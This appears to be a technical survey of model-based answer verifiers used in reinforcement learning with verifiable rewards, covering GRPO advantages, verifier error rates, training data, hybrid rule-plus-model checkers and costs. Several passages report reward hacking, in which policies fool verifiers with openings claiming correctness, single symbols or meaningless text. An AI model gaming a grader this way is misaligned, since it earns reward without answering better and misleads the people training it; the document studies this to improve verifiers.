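# Model-based answer verifiers for reinforcement learning on free-form questions

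## The reward, the reference answer and the checker

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on questions with known answers. The model writes several responses to each question, a checker compares each response's final answer with the known one, and a match earns a reward. Training then makes responses like the rewarded ones more likely. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies on checker errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) write that most open reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) now rely on this method.

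Researchers call the model in training the policy. Each question comes with a reference answer, which the method treats as correct. A rule-based checker is a program that compares the policy's answer with the reference as strings, numbers or symbols. If both answers are 12, a few lines of code can confirm the match. Many questions in chemistry, medicine or economics have free-form answers, such as a phrase, a quantity with units, or an expression that people can write in many ways. For these, a growing number of groups use a model-based verifier, a second language model that reads the question, the reference and the response and judges whether the two answers match.

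### From answers to a training signal

For each question, the policy samples a group of responses, which differ because the sampling is random. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose reasoning model made the method popular, used 16 per question in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each response contains reasoning and then a final answer, which the policy is instructed to put in a fixed place, such as a box. The checker extracts that answer, ignores the reasoning, and returns a binary reward of 1 if the answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Some verifiers instead return a soft reward, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

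A reward of 1 means little on its own, since on an easy question every response earns it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), therefore scores each response against the others in its group. For $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

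where std is the standard deviation. If the advantage is positive, the algorithm makes the response more likely; if it is negative, less likely; and its size sets how hard the algorithm pushes. Only the pattern of rewards matters, so 10 and 0, or 1 and −1, would give the same advantages as 1 and 0. Every token in a response (a word or a piece of one) gets the same advantage. A verdict on a six-character answer can thus act on thousands of tokens of reasoning that the checker never looked at.

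Suppose the policy samples four responses, A to D, of which only A and B are correct. A perfect checker gives rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 for the correct responses and −1 for the wrong ones. If the checker instead rejects B, perhaps because B ends in "0.5" and the reference is "1/2", the rewards become 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$.

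| Response | Final answer | Reward, faultless checker | Advantage | Reward, B rejected | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +1.73 |
| B | correct | 1 | +1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | wrong | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | wrong | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |

The algorithm now pushes against B as hard as against the two wrong responses, C and D. The mistake also increases the push towards A by almost three quarters and reduces the push against C and D by about two fifths. How much this matters depends on how A and B differ. If they differ only in notation, the policy learns to write fractions, which does little harm. If B had the better method, training has made that method rarer.

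Accepting a wrong answer is at least as bad as rejecting a right one. If the checker had accepted A, B and C, each would have an advantage of +0.58 and D would have −1.73, so the algorithm would reinforce C's wrong answer as strongly as the right ones.

Suppose instead that the checker rejects A as well as B. All four rewards are then 0, so each equals the mean and every numerator in the formula is zero. (The standard deviation is zero too, so programmers add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) GRPO learns from differences in reward within the group, so when every advantage is zero, the question contributes no gradient, meaning no direction in which to move the policy's parameters. The same happens when all four rewards are 1.

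Such groups are common even when the checker makes no mistakes. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that the share of questions the policy always got right kept rising during training, which left fewer useful questions in each batch. The researchers discarded every group with uniform rewards and kept sampling until the batch was full of groups with mixed rewards. Adding this step to their other changes raised their model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%.

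False rejections do extra harm on hard questions. If only one response in 16 is correct, that response would have an advantage of +3.87, a very strong signal. If the checker rejects it, all 16 responses get the same reward and the signal disappears. A filter like the one in *DAPO* would then discard the question as if the policy could not answer it.

### False negatives and false positives

A false negative is a correct answer that the checker rejects, and a false positive is a wrong answer that it accepts. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give each its own error rate, which is sensible because a checker can be prone to one and nearly free of the other. Here are invented counts for a checker that has judged 100 responses:

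| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 48 | 12 (false negatives) | 60 |
| Wrong answer | 2 (false positives) | 38 | 40 |

Recall is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, here 48 of 60, or 80%. The false-negative rate is the remaining 20%. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, here 48 of 50, or 96%. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, here 2 of 40, or 5%.

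Precision depends on the policy as well as on the checker. If both error rates stay the same but a weaker policy gets only 10 of its 100 responses right, the checker accepts 8 correct answers and, on average, 4.5 wrong ones, so its precision drops to 64%. Precision measured on one policy and one set of questions may therefore be a poor guide to precision on another policy or set of questions.

The designer must also first decide what "correct" means. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the designer wants valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive. Designers usually require only a correct final answer. Even by that standard, false positives that the policy can learn to trigger are worse than others, because they let it raise its reward without answering any better. Researchers call this reward hacking.

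### Correct answers that rules reject

*General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents three cases in which a rule-based checker rejected a correct answer and the paper's model-based verifier accepted it.

| Question | Reference answer | Policy's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric equation of the line perpendicular to the surface $z = x^2 + y^2$ where $x = 4$, $y = 1$ | x = 4 + 8t, y = 1 + 2t, z = 17 − t | 4 + 8t, 1 + 2t, 17 − t |
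| Partial pressures in a solution of ethanol and 1-propanol | 30.0 torr, 26.3 torr | A full sentence that gives 30.0 torr for ethanol and 26.32 torr for 1-propanol |
| Work done in pushing a 1 kg box for 1 metre against friction | 4.9 J | 4.9 N·m |

A programmer could write a rule for each of these cases. Removing "x =", "y =" and "z =" would make the two answers for the line match. But the same line has infinitely many parametric equations, and no text cleanup would turn 12 + 8t, 3 + 2t, 16 − t, which is equally correct, into the reference. For the pressures, the rule would have to find the numbers in a sentence, match each to the right substance, and accept 26.32 as 26.3. For the box, a conversion table would work, because the joule and the newton-metre are equal as units of energy. But the newton-metre is also the usual unit of torque, and the table would accept an answer in joules to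 a question about torque, which should be treated with suspicion. Whether the two units are interchangeable depends on the question, and a rule that compares only the two answers doesn't take the question into account.

Ma and colleagues chose these cases to show rules failing, so they can't be used to estimate how often rules fail. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough estimate of how many questions rules can easily handle, based on real exam questions. It found that 60.3% of the mathematics problems had a single-term numerical answer that rules could verify, compared with 45.4% of questions across many subjects.

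The mathematics questions in their study came from Chinese educational websites and covered elementary to high school. The multi-subject questions were college-level multiple-choice items in at least 48 subjects. The researchers removed the wrong options and used the correct one as a free-form reference answer. The reference answers in the mathematics test set averaged 34 to 54 words, depending on school level, compared with about one word in GSM8K and MATH, the two small sets of mathematics problems that much early work relied on. Some of the extra words are working rather than the answer, and some questions have several parts, but a program has to parse all of the text.

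The two percentages are not a lower limit on what rules can do, and I would not read them as an upper limit either, since a good symbolic checker can also handle many expressions and a string comparison can handle a multiple-choice letter.

Even a question that looks easy to check can produce a false negative, for example when the policy writes "a half" and the reference answer is 0.5.

*DAPO* avoided the problem by changing the questions. Where the answer had the form $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, a language model rewrote the question to ask for $a+b+c$. The resulting dataset has about 17,000 problems, all with integer answers. This method works well for competition mathematics, but it can't be used when the answer is a diagnosis or a legal principle, because such answers contain no integers to add.

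### Matching a reference and judging without one

A language model may be able to grade answers to questions it could not solve itself, because a reference answer makes the task much smaller. In the case of the two partial pressures, the verifier only has to check whether 26.32 torr agrees with 26.3 torr, which requires no knowledge of how vapour pressure depends on the composition of a solution. Without the reference, it would have to solve the problem itself or search the response for an error, which Su and colleagues consider as hard as finding the first mistake in a chain of reasoning.

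Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) define two reward functions in *VerifyBench*. A reference-free reward $R(q, r)$ depends on the question and the response, while a reference-based reward $R(q, gt, r)$ also depends on the reference answer, or ground truth, $gt$. They then measured how much the reference improves a model's accuracy as a judge. Their test has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one wrong response according to human annotators, so blind guessing would score 50%. The open model Qwen3-32B judged 95.8% of the responses correctly with the reference in the prompt and 78.9% without it. Eleven of the twelve models tested were less accurate without the reference, by between 5.6 and 19 percentage points. The exception was a model with one billion parameters that scored about 44%, below chance, either way.

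The advantage depends on the verifier following the reference, which it may not do. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the references in four question sets with wrong ones and asked thirteen models to grade strictly against whatever reference they received. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. It often rejected an answer that plainly matched the reference, because the reference contradicted what the model had learned in training. When the replacements agreed with a judge's own beliefs, the drop almost disappeared. Larger models were not reliably better, and neither worked examples nor more detailed instructions solved the problem. Models that reason before giving a verdict lost less accuracy. GPT-5, for example, lost only 2.3 points on the same questions.

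Some of those swaps were absurd, and a training set with sound references would contain few like them. GPT-4o lost 22 points on the science questions when the wrong references were plausible, and 49 when they were random. The worry for RLVR is slightly different: on a hard question, the reference may be right and the verifier's own answer wrong. A verifier that relies on its own answer would then reject correct responses on just the questions where the policy has most to learn. The experiment did not measure this, but its results make the problem likely enough to check for.

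### From rules to verifiers

*DeepSeekMath* describes the first GRPO runs, in early 2024, which scored responses with a reward model trained on rule-based judgements. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name RLVR in November of that year. Its team replaced the reward model with direct checks on roughly 30,000 prompts. About half were mathematics problems from GSM8K and MATH, where the answer had to match exactly, and the rest were instructions with constraints that a program can test. The team left more complex verifiers to future work. In January 2025 DeepSeek applied rule-based rewards at a much larger scale, and its model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The company avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies hack them in long training runs.

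That objection also applies to model-based verifiers, since they put a neural network back into the reward, though one that is given a reference answer. Researchers tried them anyway. Su and colleagues mention a 2024 medical model whose developers used GPT-4o as the verifier, and a mathematics-only verifier that the Chinese company behind the Kimi models trained on about 800,000 examples. Their own paper, in March 2025, extended RLVR to medicine, chemistry, psychology, economics and education with a single verifier of seven billion parameters. Ma and colleagues followed in May with about 230,000 questions from the web, in subjects from physics to finance. They judged a top commercial model too expensive to use for every response, so they trained a verifier of 1.5 billion parameters instead.

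## How model-based verifiers are built and used

Ma and colleagues print one complete judgement by General-Verifier, their model of 1.5 billion parameters. The question asks for the solution of a differential equation:

$$x\frac{dy}{dx} + y = x^2y^2$$

In one example, the reference answer is $1/y = -x^2 + Cx$, where $C$ is any constant, and the policy's answer is $y = 1/(Cx - x^2)$. A program extracts the answer from the policy's response by looking for a box or a phrase such as "the solution is:". It then puts the question, the reference and the extracted answer into a fixed prompt, with instructions to check whether the two answers are equivalent and a note that there is no need to solve the problem again.

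General-Verifier copies both answers, reorders the terms of the reference, takes the reciprocal of each side and arrives at the policy's answer. It ends with "Final Decision: Yes", which the training program converts into a reward.

The verifier doesn't check whether the reference is complete. In this example, both answers omit $y = 0$, which also solves the equation. A policy that added "or $y = 0$" would have given a better solution but might have lost its reward, because its answer would no longer match the reference.

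### What the verifier reads

General-Verifier depends on the extraction step. If the policy forgets the box, the verifier has nothing to judge, however good the answer was.

RM-7B, the seven-billion-parameter verifier of Su and colleagues, reads the question, the reference answer and the last line of the policy's response, so the answer doesn't need to be in a box. The policy is instructed to reason first and give its answer on that last line. Su and colleagues wanted to avoid strict formats, partly because earlier work had found that rewarding a format can discourage a model from exploring. Putting the answer on the last line is still a format requirement, though, and if the policy adds a closing remark or reaches the 1,024-token limit in the middle of a calculation, the verifier receives a line with no answer in it. Some questions also need several results on that line. For example, the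 reference answer to a question about a retaining wall is "2.67; 1.73", the safety factors against sliding and tipping.

*xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives its verifier the whole response. The verifier was built to score models on benchmarks, where evaluators can't rely on every model to put its answer in the same place. It therefore has to find the final answer before comparing it with the reference, which is harder when a response reaches one result and later replaces it with another. Some responses in the paper's data ran to more than 6,000 characters. Long inputs take longer to process, and in RLVR they would also give the policy more room to write something that sways the verdict.

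Designers also have to decide whether to include the question in the verifier's prompt. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) leaves it out for models not trained as verifiers, to keep them from overthinking, and includes it for trained verifiers. Leaving out the question is reasonable when comparing 4/7 with 0.571, but riskier when comparing newton-metres with joules, where, as in the previous section, the verdict depends on the question.

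### When the answer is unclear

All of these verifiers must give a yes-or-no verdict. RM-7B's prompt tells the verifier to treat an answer as wrong if it is unclear, incomplete or ambiguous, so a policy gains nothing by listing two answers and leaving the verifier to pick one. The shorter prompt from Huang and colleagues tells the verifier to reject nonsense, such as a random string. General-Verifier's prompt has no rule for doubtful cases.

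In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) built a small verifier of the same name to recheck answers that a rule-based checker has rejected. Its prompt begins by describing a false negative as an essentially correct answer that failed over a minor discrepancy, followed by the question of whether the given answer is correct. This wording may make a model more likely to accept answers than RM-7B's prompt does, although nobody seems to have compared the two prompts on the same answers.

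The human annotators who labelled data for xVerify had more detailed rules:

- If a response keeps changing its answer and never settles, it is wrong.
- If the text breaks off during a final check but gave a clear answer earlier, the earlier answer counts.
- If a multiple-choice response names the right letter but copies out the wrong option, it is wrong, because the content outranks the letter.
- If a response has nothing to do with the question but happens to contain the right answer, it is wrong.

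Annotators could also leave a case in an unfamiliar field to someone better qualified, but a verifier cannot do this during training. The nearest equivalent is a soft reward, which RM-7B can give by returning its probability of a positive verdict.

### A verdict alone, or reasoning first

General-Verifier writes out its comparison before giving a verdict. RM-7B, TinyV and xVerify give only a verdict. The verdict is YES or NO in RM-7B's printed prompt (1 or 0 in the paper's formulas) and True or False in TinyV's. Papers use the term "generative" differently. Su and colleagues call RM-7B "generative" because a language model produces its verdict as text, whereas Huang and colleagues use the word for verifiers that write out reasoning and call xVerify "discriminative".

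The case for reasoning is easy to see in an example from Huang and colleagues. The reference is $C_n^4$, the number of ways to choose four things from $n$, and the policy's answer is

$$\frac{n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)}{24}$$

A verifier that writes out its working can expand the first expression and compare it with the second, while one that gives only a verdict has to recognise the match without writing anything out. This may not matter much for most answers, because they differ from the reference answer only by a missing unit or a bracket.

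Xu and colleagues compared their verifier, TinyV, with TinyV-Think, a version trained to write an analysis before its verdict. They used each to train a policy on mathematics, and the two policies performed about equally well. But training took 53.73 hours for TinyV-Think and 18.71 hours for TinyV, so they dropped the reasoning version. Their result covers mathematics problems with boxed answers, and reasoning might be more useful in fields where it takes several steps to establish that two answers are equivalent.

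Chen and colleagues found that reasoning added less to the cost when they used GPT-4o as a judge. Asking it to reason before giving a verdict raised the cost of running their test set from $13.09 to $20.15 and improved accuracy by about half a percentage point. On a second, more varied set, reasoning made it slightly less accurate.

Training a verifier to reason is also harder, because it requires examples of reasoning. Su and colleagues had verdicts from a larger model but no explanations, so they tried using reinforcement learning to make their verifier produce more than a verdict. This worked less well than training it to imitate the verdicts. Huang and colleagues generated their own examples by having a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model judge each answer eight times. They kept the judgements that agreed with GPT-4o, removed duplicates and trained the model on the roughly 20,000 that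 remained.

Huang and colleagues nonetheless recommend verifiers that give only a verdict, because an answer can manipulate a verifier's written reasoning. If an answer opens by claiming to be correct, the verifier may repeat the claim and then agree with it. When the researchers added such openings to wrong answers, the verifier they had trained on 20,000 judgements was fooled 35% of the time. During reinforcement learning, policies fooled the same verifier in cruder ways, mostly by answering with a single symbol or a long stretch of meaningless text. The researchers suspect that training on verdicts alone also teaches a model to ignore irrelevant features of the text.

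### Where the training examples come from

Each training example for a verifier consists of a question, a reference answer, a response and a label for whether the response is correct. The questions and reference answers already exist, so the four recipes below differ mainly in where the responses and labels come from.

To build RM-7B, Su and colleagues set aside 40,000 of their exam questions and ran ordinary reinforcement learning on them with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, as the policy. The policy wrote four responses to each question, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much larger model from the same family, judged each response. Its verdicts served as the rewards. The researchers saved the responses and verdicts as 160,000 training examples, with no human labels, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them to predict the larger model's verdicts. They excluded the 40,000 questions from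 all later experiments.

Su and colleagues trained their verifier on responses saved throughout an RL run, although taking them all from one finished model would have been simpler. A verifier in RLVR has to judge a policy that keeps changing. Early on, the policy makes many mistakes and formats its answers badly; later it makes fewer mistakes, of different kinds. The saved responses include all these stages, and Su and colleagues suggest that this variety may make the verifier more robust. That is plausible, but they didn't compare it with a verifier trained on a fixed model's responses.

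The method can also pass the 72-billion-parameter judge's mistakes on to RM-7B. During that first run, the policy was trained to earn reward from the judge. If it found a wrong answer that the judge accepted, that answer was labeled "correct" in RM-7B's training data. The data was also unlikely to include wrong answers that would fool only RM-7B, because RM-7B did not exist yet and the policy was not rewarded for finding them.

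Ma and colleagues trained General-Verifier on responses from a finished model, Google's commercial Gemini 2.0 Flash. While preparing their questions, they had Gemini write eight solutions to each one and dropped any question it always got right or always got wrong. They then used the solutions and Gemini's judgements of them to train the verifier, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics. The verifier learned to write a line of reasoning and then a verdict.

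This reuses work the researchers had to do anyway, but it means Gemini graded its own answers. Lee and colleagues found that judges often go by their own answer when it conflicts with the reference, so Gemini may have marked some of its wrong answers as correct because it would still give them. The responses also came from a model stronger than most of the policies the verifier would later judge, and weaker policies make different mistakes.

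Xu and colleagues designed TinyV's data around one kind of error:

1. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, wrote four responses to each problem in a large mathematics collection.
2. The researchers kept the responses that had a boxed answer but that Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker, had rejected.
3. Two language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini, re-examined these rejections. A response counted as a false negative only if both models judged it correct.
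4. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also invented false negatives by rewriting correct answers with different notation, rounding or algebra, and language models checked that the new versions were still correct.
5. From 638,000 labelled examples, the researchers drew 159,000 with equal numbers of "True" and "False", and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on them.

The equal split keeps the verifier from learning that one verdict is usually right. RM-7B's examples were probably much less balanced. Its policy started at about 15% accuracy on questions of this type, and similar runs ended below 30%, so most of the 160,000 labels must have been rejections.

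xVerify is the only one of the four whose training labels come partly from people. Chen and colleagues collected 191,600 responses from 19 models on 24 question sets in Chinese and English, and selected 36,941 for training. GPT-4o labelled each one twice, with two different prompts. People then labelled the harder mathematics problems and any response on which GPT-4o had disagreed with itself. Eight annotators worked for three weeks on this and on the test data, which people labelled in full.

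The team then added harder variants. They changed option letters to numerals, rewrote mathematical answers in three to five equivalent forms, and reworded the final sentence with over 1,000 patterns that combined new phrasing, symbols around the answer and extra punctuation. This brought the training set to 43,204 examples, which they used to fine-tune 14 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

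| Verifier | Parameters | Who wrote the responses | Who labelled them | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-7B | 7 billion | A 7-billion-parameter policy during training | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Verdict |
| General-Verifier | 1.5 billion | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Reasoning, then verdict |
| TinyV | 1.5 billion | A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model; variants by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Language models | Verdict |
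| xVerify | 0.5 to 32 billion | 15 different models | GPT-4o and people | Verdict |

A model can serve as a verifier without special training. In their main experiment, Huang and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, as released. They could use such a modest model because it wasn't the only check on the answers.

### Rules first, then the model

In a hybrid verifier, a rule-based checker judges every answer first. Answers it accepts are rewarded, and a model-based verifier makes the final decision on the rest. TinyV checks the answers that Prime Verifier rejects, and Huang and colleagues use their small reasoning model in the same way after Math-Verify, a rule-based checker from Hugging Face.

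The rule-based checker runs first because good ones seldom accept a wrong answer, so the model doesn't need to review the answers they accept. This order also keeps easy questions from reaching the model, which can get them wrong. On one mathematics set, the small reasoning model alone accepted only 78% of correct answers, apparently because its reasoning led it to reject obvious matches. With Math-Verify run first, the two together accepted 97.6%.

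Suppose the rule-based checker accepts a share $\rho_1$ of correct answers and a share $\phi_1$ of wrong ones. Of the answers it passes on, the model accepts a share $\rho_2$ of the correct ones and $\phi_2$ of the wrong ones. The hybrid then has

$$\text{recall} = \rho_1 + (1-\rho_1)\,\rho_2 \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \phi_1 + (1-\phi_1)\,\phi_2$$

When a model rechecks only the answers that a rule-based checker rejects, neither recall nor the false-positive rate can fall below the rule-based checker's. The hypothetical checker from the previous section accepted 48 of 60 correct answers and 2 of 40 wrong ones, so it sends the other 12 correct answers and 38 wrong ones to the model. If the model accepts 9 of the 12 and 2 of the 38, recall rises from 80% to 95%, but the false-positive rate doubles from 5% to 10%.

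In a hybrid verifier, the model checks only the answers that the rules reject, so it can correct the rules' false negatives but cannot remove their false positives, and it may add more. Its mistakes matter more than its small role might suggest, because these answers are hard to judge. Most are wrong, and the correct ones are written in the most unusual forms. A verifier that does well on ordinary responses may do worse on these, which is a good reason to train on rejected answers, as Xu and colleagues did.

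### What verification costs

RLVR can require millions of judgements. In some runs, Ma and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 1,024 questions at every step for up to 400 steps, or up to about 3.3 million responses. Chen and colleagues paid GPT-4o about a fifth of a cent per judgement. At that price, verifying a 400-step run would cost roughly $7,000, though less if the judge read only short extracted answers. A well-funded company could afford that, but a university group repeating the experiment a dozen times would probably train a small verifier.

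Even a small verifier needs processors. In Ma and colleagues' earlier runs, the software couldn't properly move the verifier in and out of memory, so they reserved two of the eight processors in each machine for it and gave the policy the other six. A newer version of the software let the two models share all eight. Huang and colleagues similarly removed the verifier from the processors whenever it had nothing to judge.

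In a hybrid verifier, the second model handles less of the work. Xu and colleagues measured only 6% overhead when they added TinyV to Prime Verifier, while Huang and colleagues report 25.7% more training time for their hybrid. Both second-stage models have about 1.5 billion parameters, but TinyV outputs one word and the other outputs its reasoning, which probably explains much of the difference. The two teams also used different questions, response lengths and hardware, so the comparison is rough.

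How much the first stage saves depends on how often the policy is right. In the invented example above, half of all answers went on to the model. On hard questions early in training, almost all answers do, because the policy is nearly always wrong.

### From verdict to reward in General-Reasoner

A positive verdict need not mean a reward of 1. General-Reasoner, the family of policies that Ma and colleagues trained with General-Verifier, received −0.5 if the program could not extract an answer. For an answer that the verifier accepted, the reward was

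$$r = 1 - 0.05 \times \min(10,\; |L_{\text{ref}} - L_{\text{ans}}|)$$

where $L_{\text{ref}}$ and $L_{\text{ans}}$ are the lengths of the reference and the policy's answer. Each unit of difference costs 0.05, up to a limit of ten units, so a correct answer always earns between 0.5 and 1. The stated purpose is to discourage excessively long output. But the formula uses the absolute difference, which means that an answer shorter than the reference loses reward too.

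Ma and colleagues do not give the unit of length. The table below applies the formula to the three correct answers from their paper shown in the previous section, measuring length first in words and then in characters.

| Correct answer | Reward if the unit is words | Reward if the unit is characters |
|---|---|---|
| The equations of the line, without "x =", "y =" and "z =" | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| The two partial pressures, in a full sentence | 0.50 | 0.50 |
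| 4.9 N·m, where the reference is 4.9 J | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The sentence about partial pressures has 17 words and its reference has four, so it reaches the limit and earns 0.5 by either count. The verifier was meant to accept answers in unfamiliar forms, but the length penalty removes up to half the reward for some of them.

GRPO can make the effect larger or smaller, because its advantages depend only on how rewards differ within a group. Ma and colleagues don't specify the reward for a wrong answer that the program can extract. If that reward is 0 and four responses earn 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, their advantages are +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. The wordy correct answer is still reinforced, but only about a fifth as strongly as the concise one.

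On an easy question, all four responses may be correct, two of them concise and two wordy. The rewards are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training penalizes the wordy answers as strongly as it would penalize wrong ones in an evenly split group. With a plain binary reward, this group would produce no training signal. As the policy improves and more groups become entirely correct, more of the training signal comes from length.

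The penalty for a missing answer has a similar effect on questions that are too hard. If all four responses are wrong and one has no extractable answer, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and −0.5. The three responses with answers each get an advantage of +0.58, and the fourth gets −1.73. This teaches the policy to present its answers properly, which is useful at the start of training, but it also reinforces any faulty reasoning in those three responses.

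### Putting judgement back into code

Some designs from 2026 move part of the verifier's work back to explicit rules. AutoVerifier handles a verifier's repeated errors with code that people can audit. If a verifier keeps rejecting answers that omit "x =", for instance, a few lines of code can remove the prefix before the comparison. Such code takes almost no compute, gives the same result every time, and can be tested on old cases. As with any rule, a fix for one question can introduce an error into another, so each new rule needs testing on answers that it should leave alone.

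Other designs keep the language model as the judge and make it follow a fixed procedure. The longer prompt from Huang and colleagues is a simple early version. It tells the verifier to review the question and reference, compare the two answers, explain step by step whether they mean the same thing, and only then decide. A prompt can't guarantee that the model carries out every step. But if the verifier writes its steps down, a researcher who finds a wrong verdict can see which step failed, which they couldn't do if the verifier only output "False".

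## Audits of rule-based checkers: how many correct answers they reject

A hybrid verifier is worth the extra computation only if the rule-based checker rejects enough correct answers that the second model would accept. Several groups have found rejection rates ranging from about 5% to nearly 80% of correct answers. Much of this variation comes from the questions, since a plain number is easier to match than a sentence. The checker's setup explains some of the rest, and a few well-known figures look far apart only because the researchers divided by different totals.

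### Shares of rejections and false-negative rates

The most quoted figure comes from the data that Xu and colleagues collected to train TinyV. Among responses to more than 250,000 mathematics problems, Prime Verifier rejected 226,000 that had a boxed answer. Two language models rechecked these rejected responses, and both marked 87,000 of them (38.5%) as correct.

The researchers read 200 of the 87,000 answers that both models had accepted and disagreed with the models on one, which lacked part of the solution. The count leaves out any correct answer that either model wrongly rejected, so the true number may be higher.

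The 38.5% is a share of rejected responses, but the paper's abstract describes it as a share of all the model's responses, which would be a much worse result. Cai and colleagues describe it correctly in their text but present it as a false-negative rate in their opening figure.

For a false-negative rate, the denominator has to be all correct answers. The following estimate ignores responses without a boxed answer:

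1. Four responses to each of 250,000 problems make 1,000,000 responses.
2. Prime Verifier rejected 226,000, so it accepted 774,000.
3. Rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, so nearly all of the 774,000 should be correct. With the 87,000 wrongly rejected, that makes 861,000 correct answers.
4. The false-negative rate is 87,000 / 861,000, or about 10%.

If 100,000 of the responses had no box, the rate would be 11.4%. Either way, the checker rejected roughly one correct answer in ten.

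The share of rejections depends heavily on how good the answering model is. Suppose a checker always rejects 10% of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one. If a share $p$ of all responses is correct, the share of rejections that are correct is

$$\frac{0.1\,p}{0.1\,p + (1-p)}$$

| Responses that are correct | Rejections that are correct |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 86% | 38% |
| 95% | 66% |

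A strong model gives few wrong answers, so the checker's mistakes make up more of what it rejects. Huang and colleagues have data that fit this pattern. On answers from a single reasoning model, Math-Verify accepted about 95% of the correct ones on MATH and 94% on DeepScaleR, a harder training set. Yet about a quarter of the rejected answers were correct on MATH, compared with roughly a tenth on DeepScaleR. (These shares are estimates from a baseline that guessed at random on the rejected answers.)

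Anyone building a hybrid verifier needs to know what share of the rule-based checker's rejections are wrong, because that is the share of the second model's checks that can recover a reward. That share is not the checker's error rate, however.

Cai and colleagues use a third denominator, the total number of responses. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, a rule-based checker rejected 52 correct answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which they report as 10.4%, and accepted no wrong ones. Elsewhere in the paper, the untrained model scores 52% on this set. If it solved a little over half of the problems here too, the checker rejected between a sixth and a fifth of its correct answers. In one case the checker rejected 0.028672 when the reference was 448/15625, which is exactly the same number.

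### Why rules reject correct answers

Xu and colleagues sorted the false negatives into seven classes, with a language model assigning the labels. The most common cause was language, meaning that the reference or the answer contained words. Formatting came second and notation third. The paper illustrates each class with examples like these:

| Class | Reference answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
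| Language | Any odd number of participants | odd |
| Formatting | 18.8° | 18.8 |
| Notation | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 |
| Equivalent expressions | $2^{-2/3}$ | $1/\sqrt[3]{4}$ |
| Numerical form | 600/7 | 85.71 |
| Sets and lists | (6,3), (9,3), (9,5), (54,5) | The same pairs in another order |
| Choice of symbols | A solution containing $\pi k$ | The same solution with $n\pi$ |

The three most common classes involve little mathematics. Better algebra software would help with the two powers of 2, but not with recognizing that "odd" answers a question about the number of participants. The problem was worst in a collection of Chinese school problems, where more than half of the rejected answers were correct.

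Some of these cases are debatable. A teacher who wanted an exact answer would mark 85.71 wrong, and the paper also counts 1.3% as correct where the reference answer is 1.27%. A stricter judge would have found fewer false negatives in the same responses.

Whether two answers match can depend on the question, as with joules and newton-metres. Huang and colleagues give the example of a question about an acute angle whose reference answer is $\pi/4$. A checker must interpret the reference as radians to accept 45°.

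A checker can also reject a correct answer because the reference answer is incomplete, and changing the checker does not fix the reference. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that collected a model's apparently wrong answers to use as bad training labels. Of those answers, 16.4% were actually correct and had been marked wrong because the reference was incomplete or the equivalence check had failed.

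### Recall on mathematics

Huang and colleagues compared three widely used checkers on the same answers. They drew 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics training sets and collected two responses per question, using four models in total. They used GPT-4o to label each response as correct or incorrect. To test GPT-4o's labelling, two people labelled 1,000 examples, including some from a fifth set outside mathematics. Cohen's kappa between their labels and GPT-4o's was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

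The table gives recall on the answers of the strongest of the four models, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% |

Precision was about 99% or higher throughout.

The paper's headline figures, an average recall of 86% and a low of 78% on Skywork-OR1, are both for the VERL checker, which comes with a popular training library and mostly compares strings. The other two checkers parse LaTeX, the markup in which models write mathematics, and reject about half as many correct answers on average. The 86% figure therefore understates how well rule-based checkers can do on mathematics.

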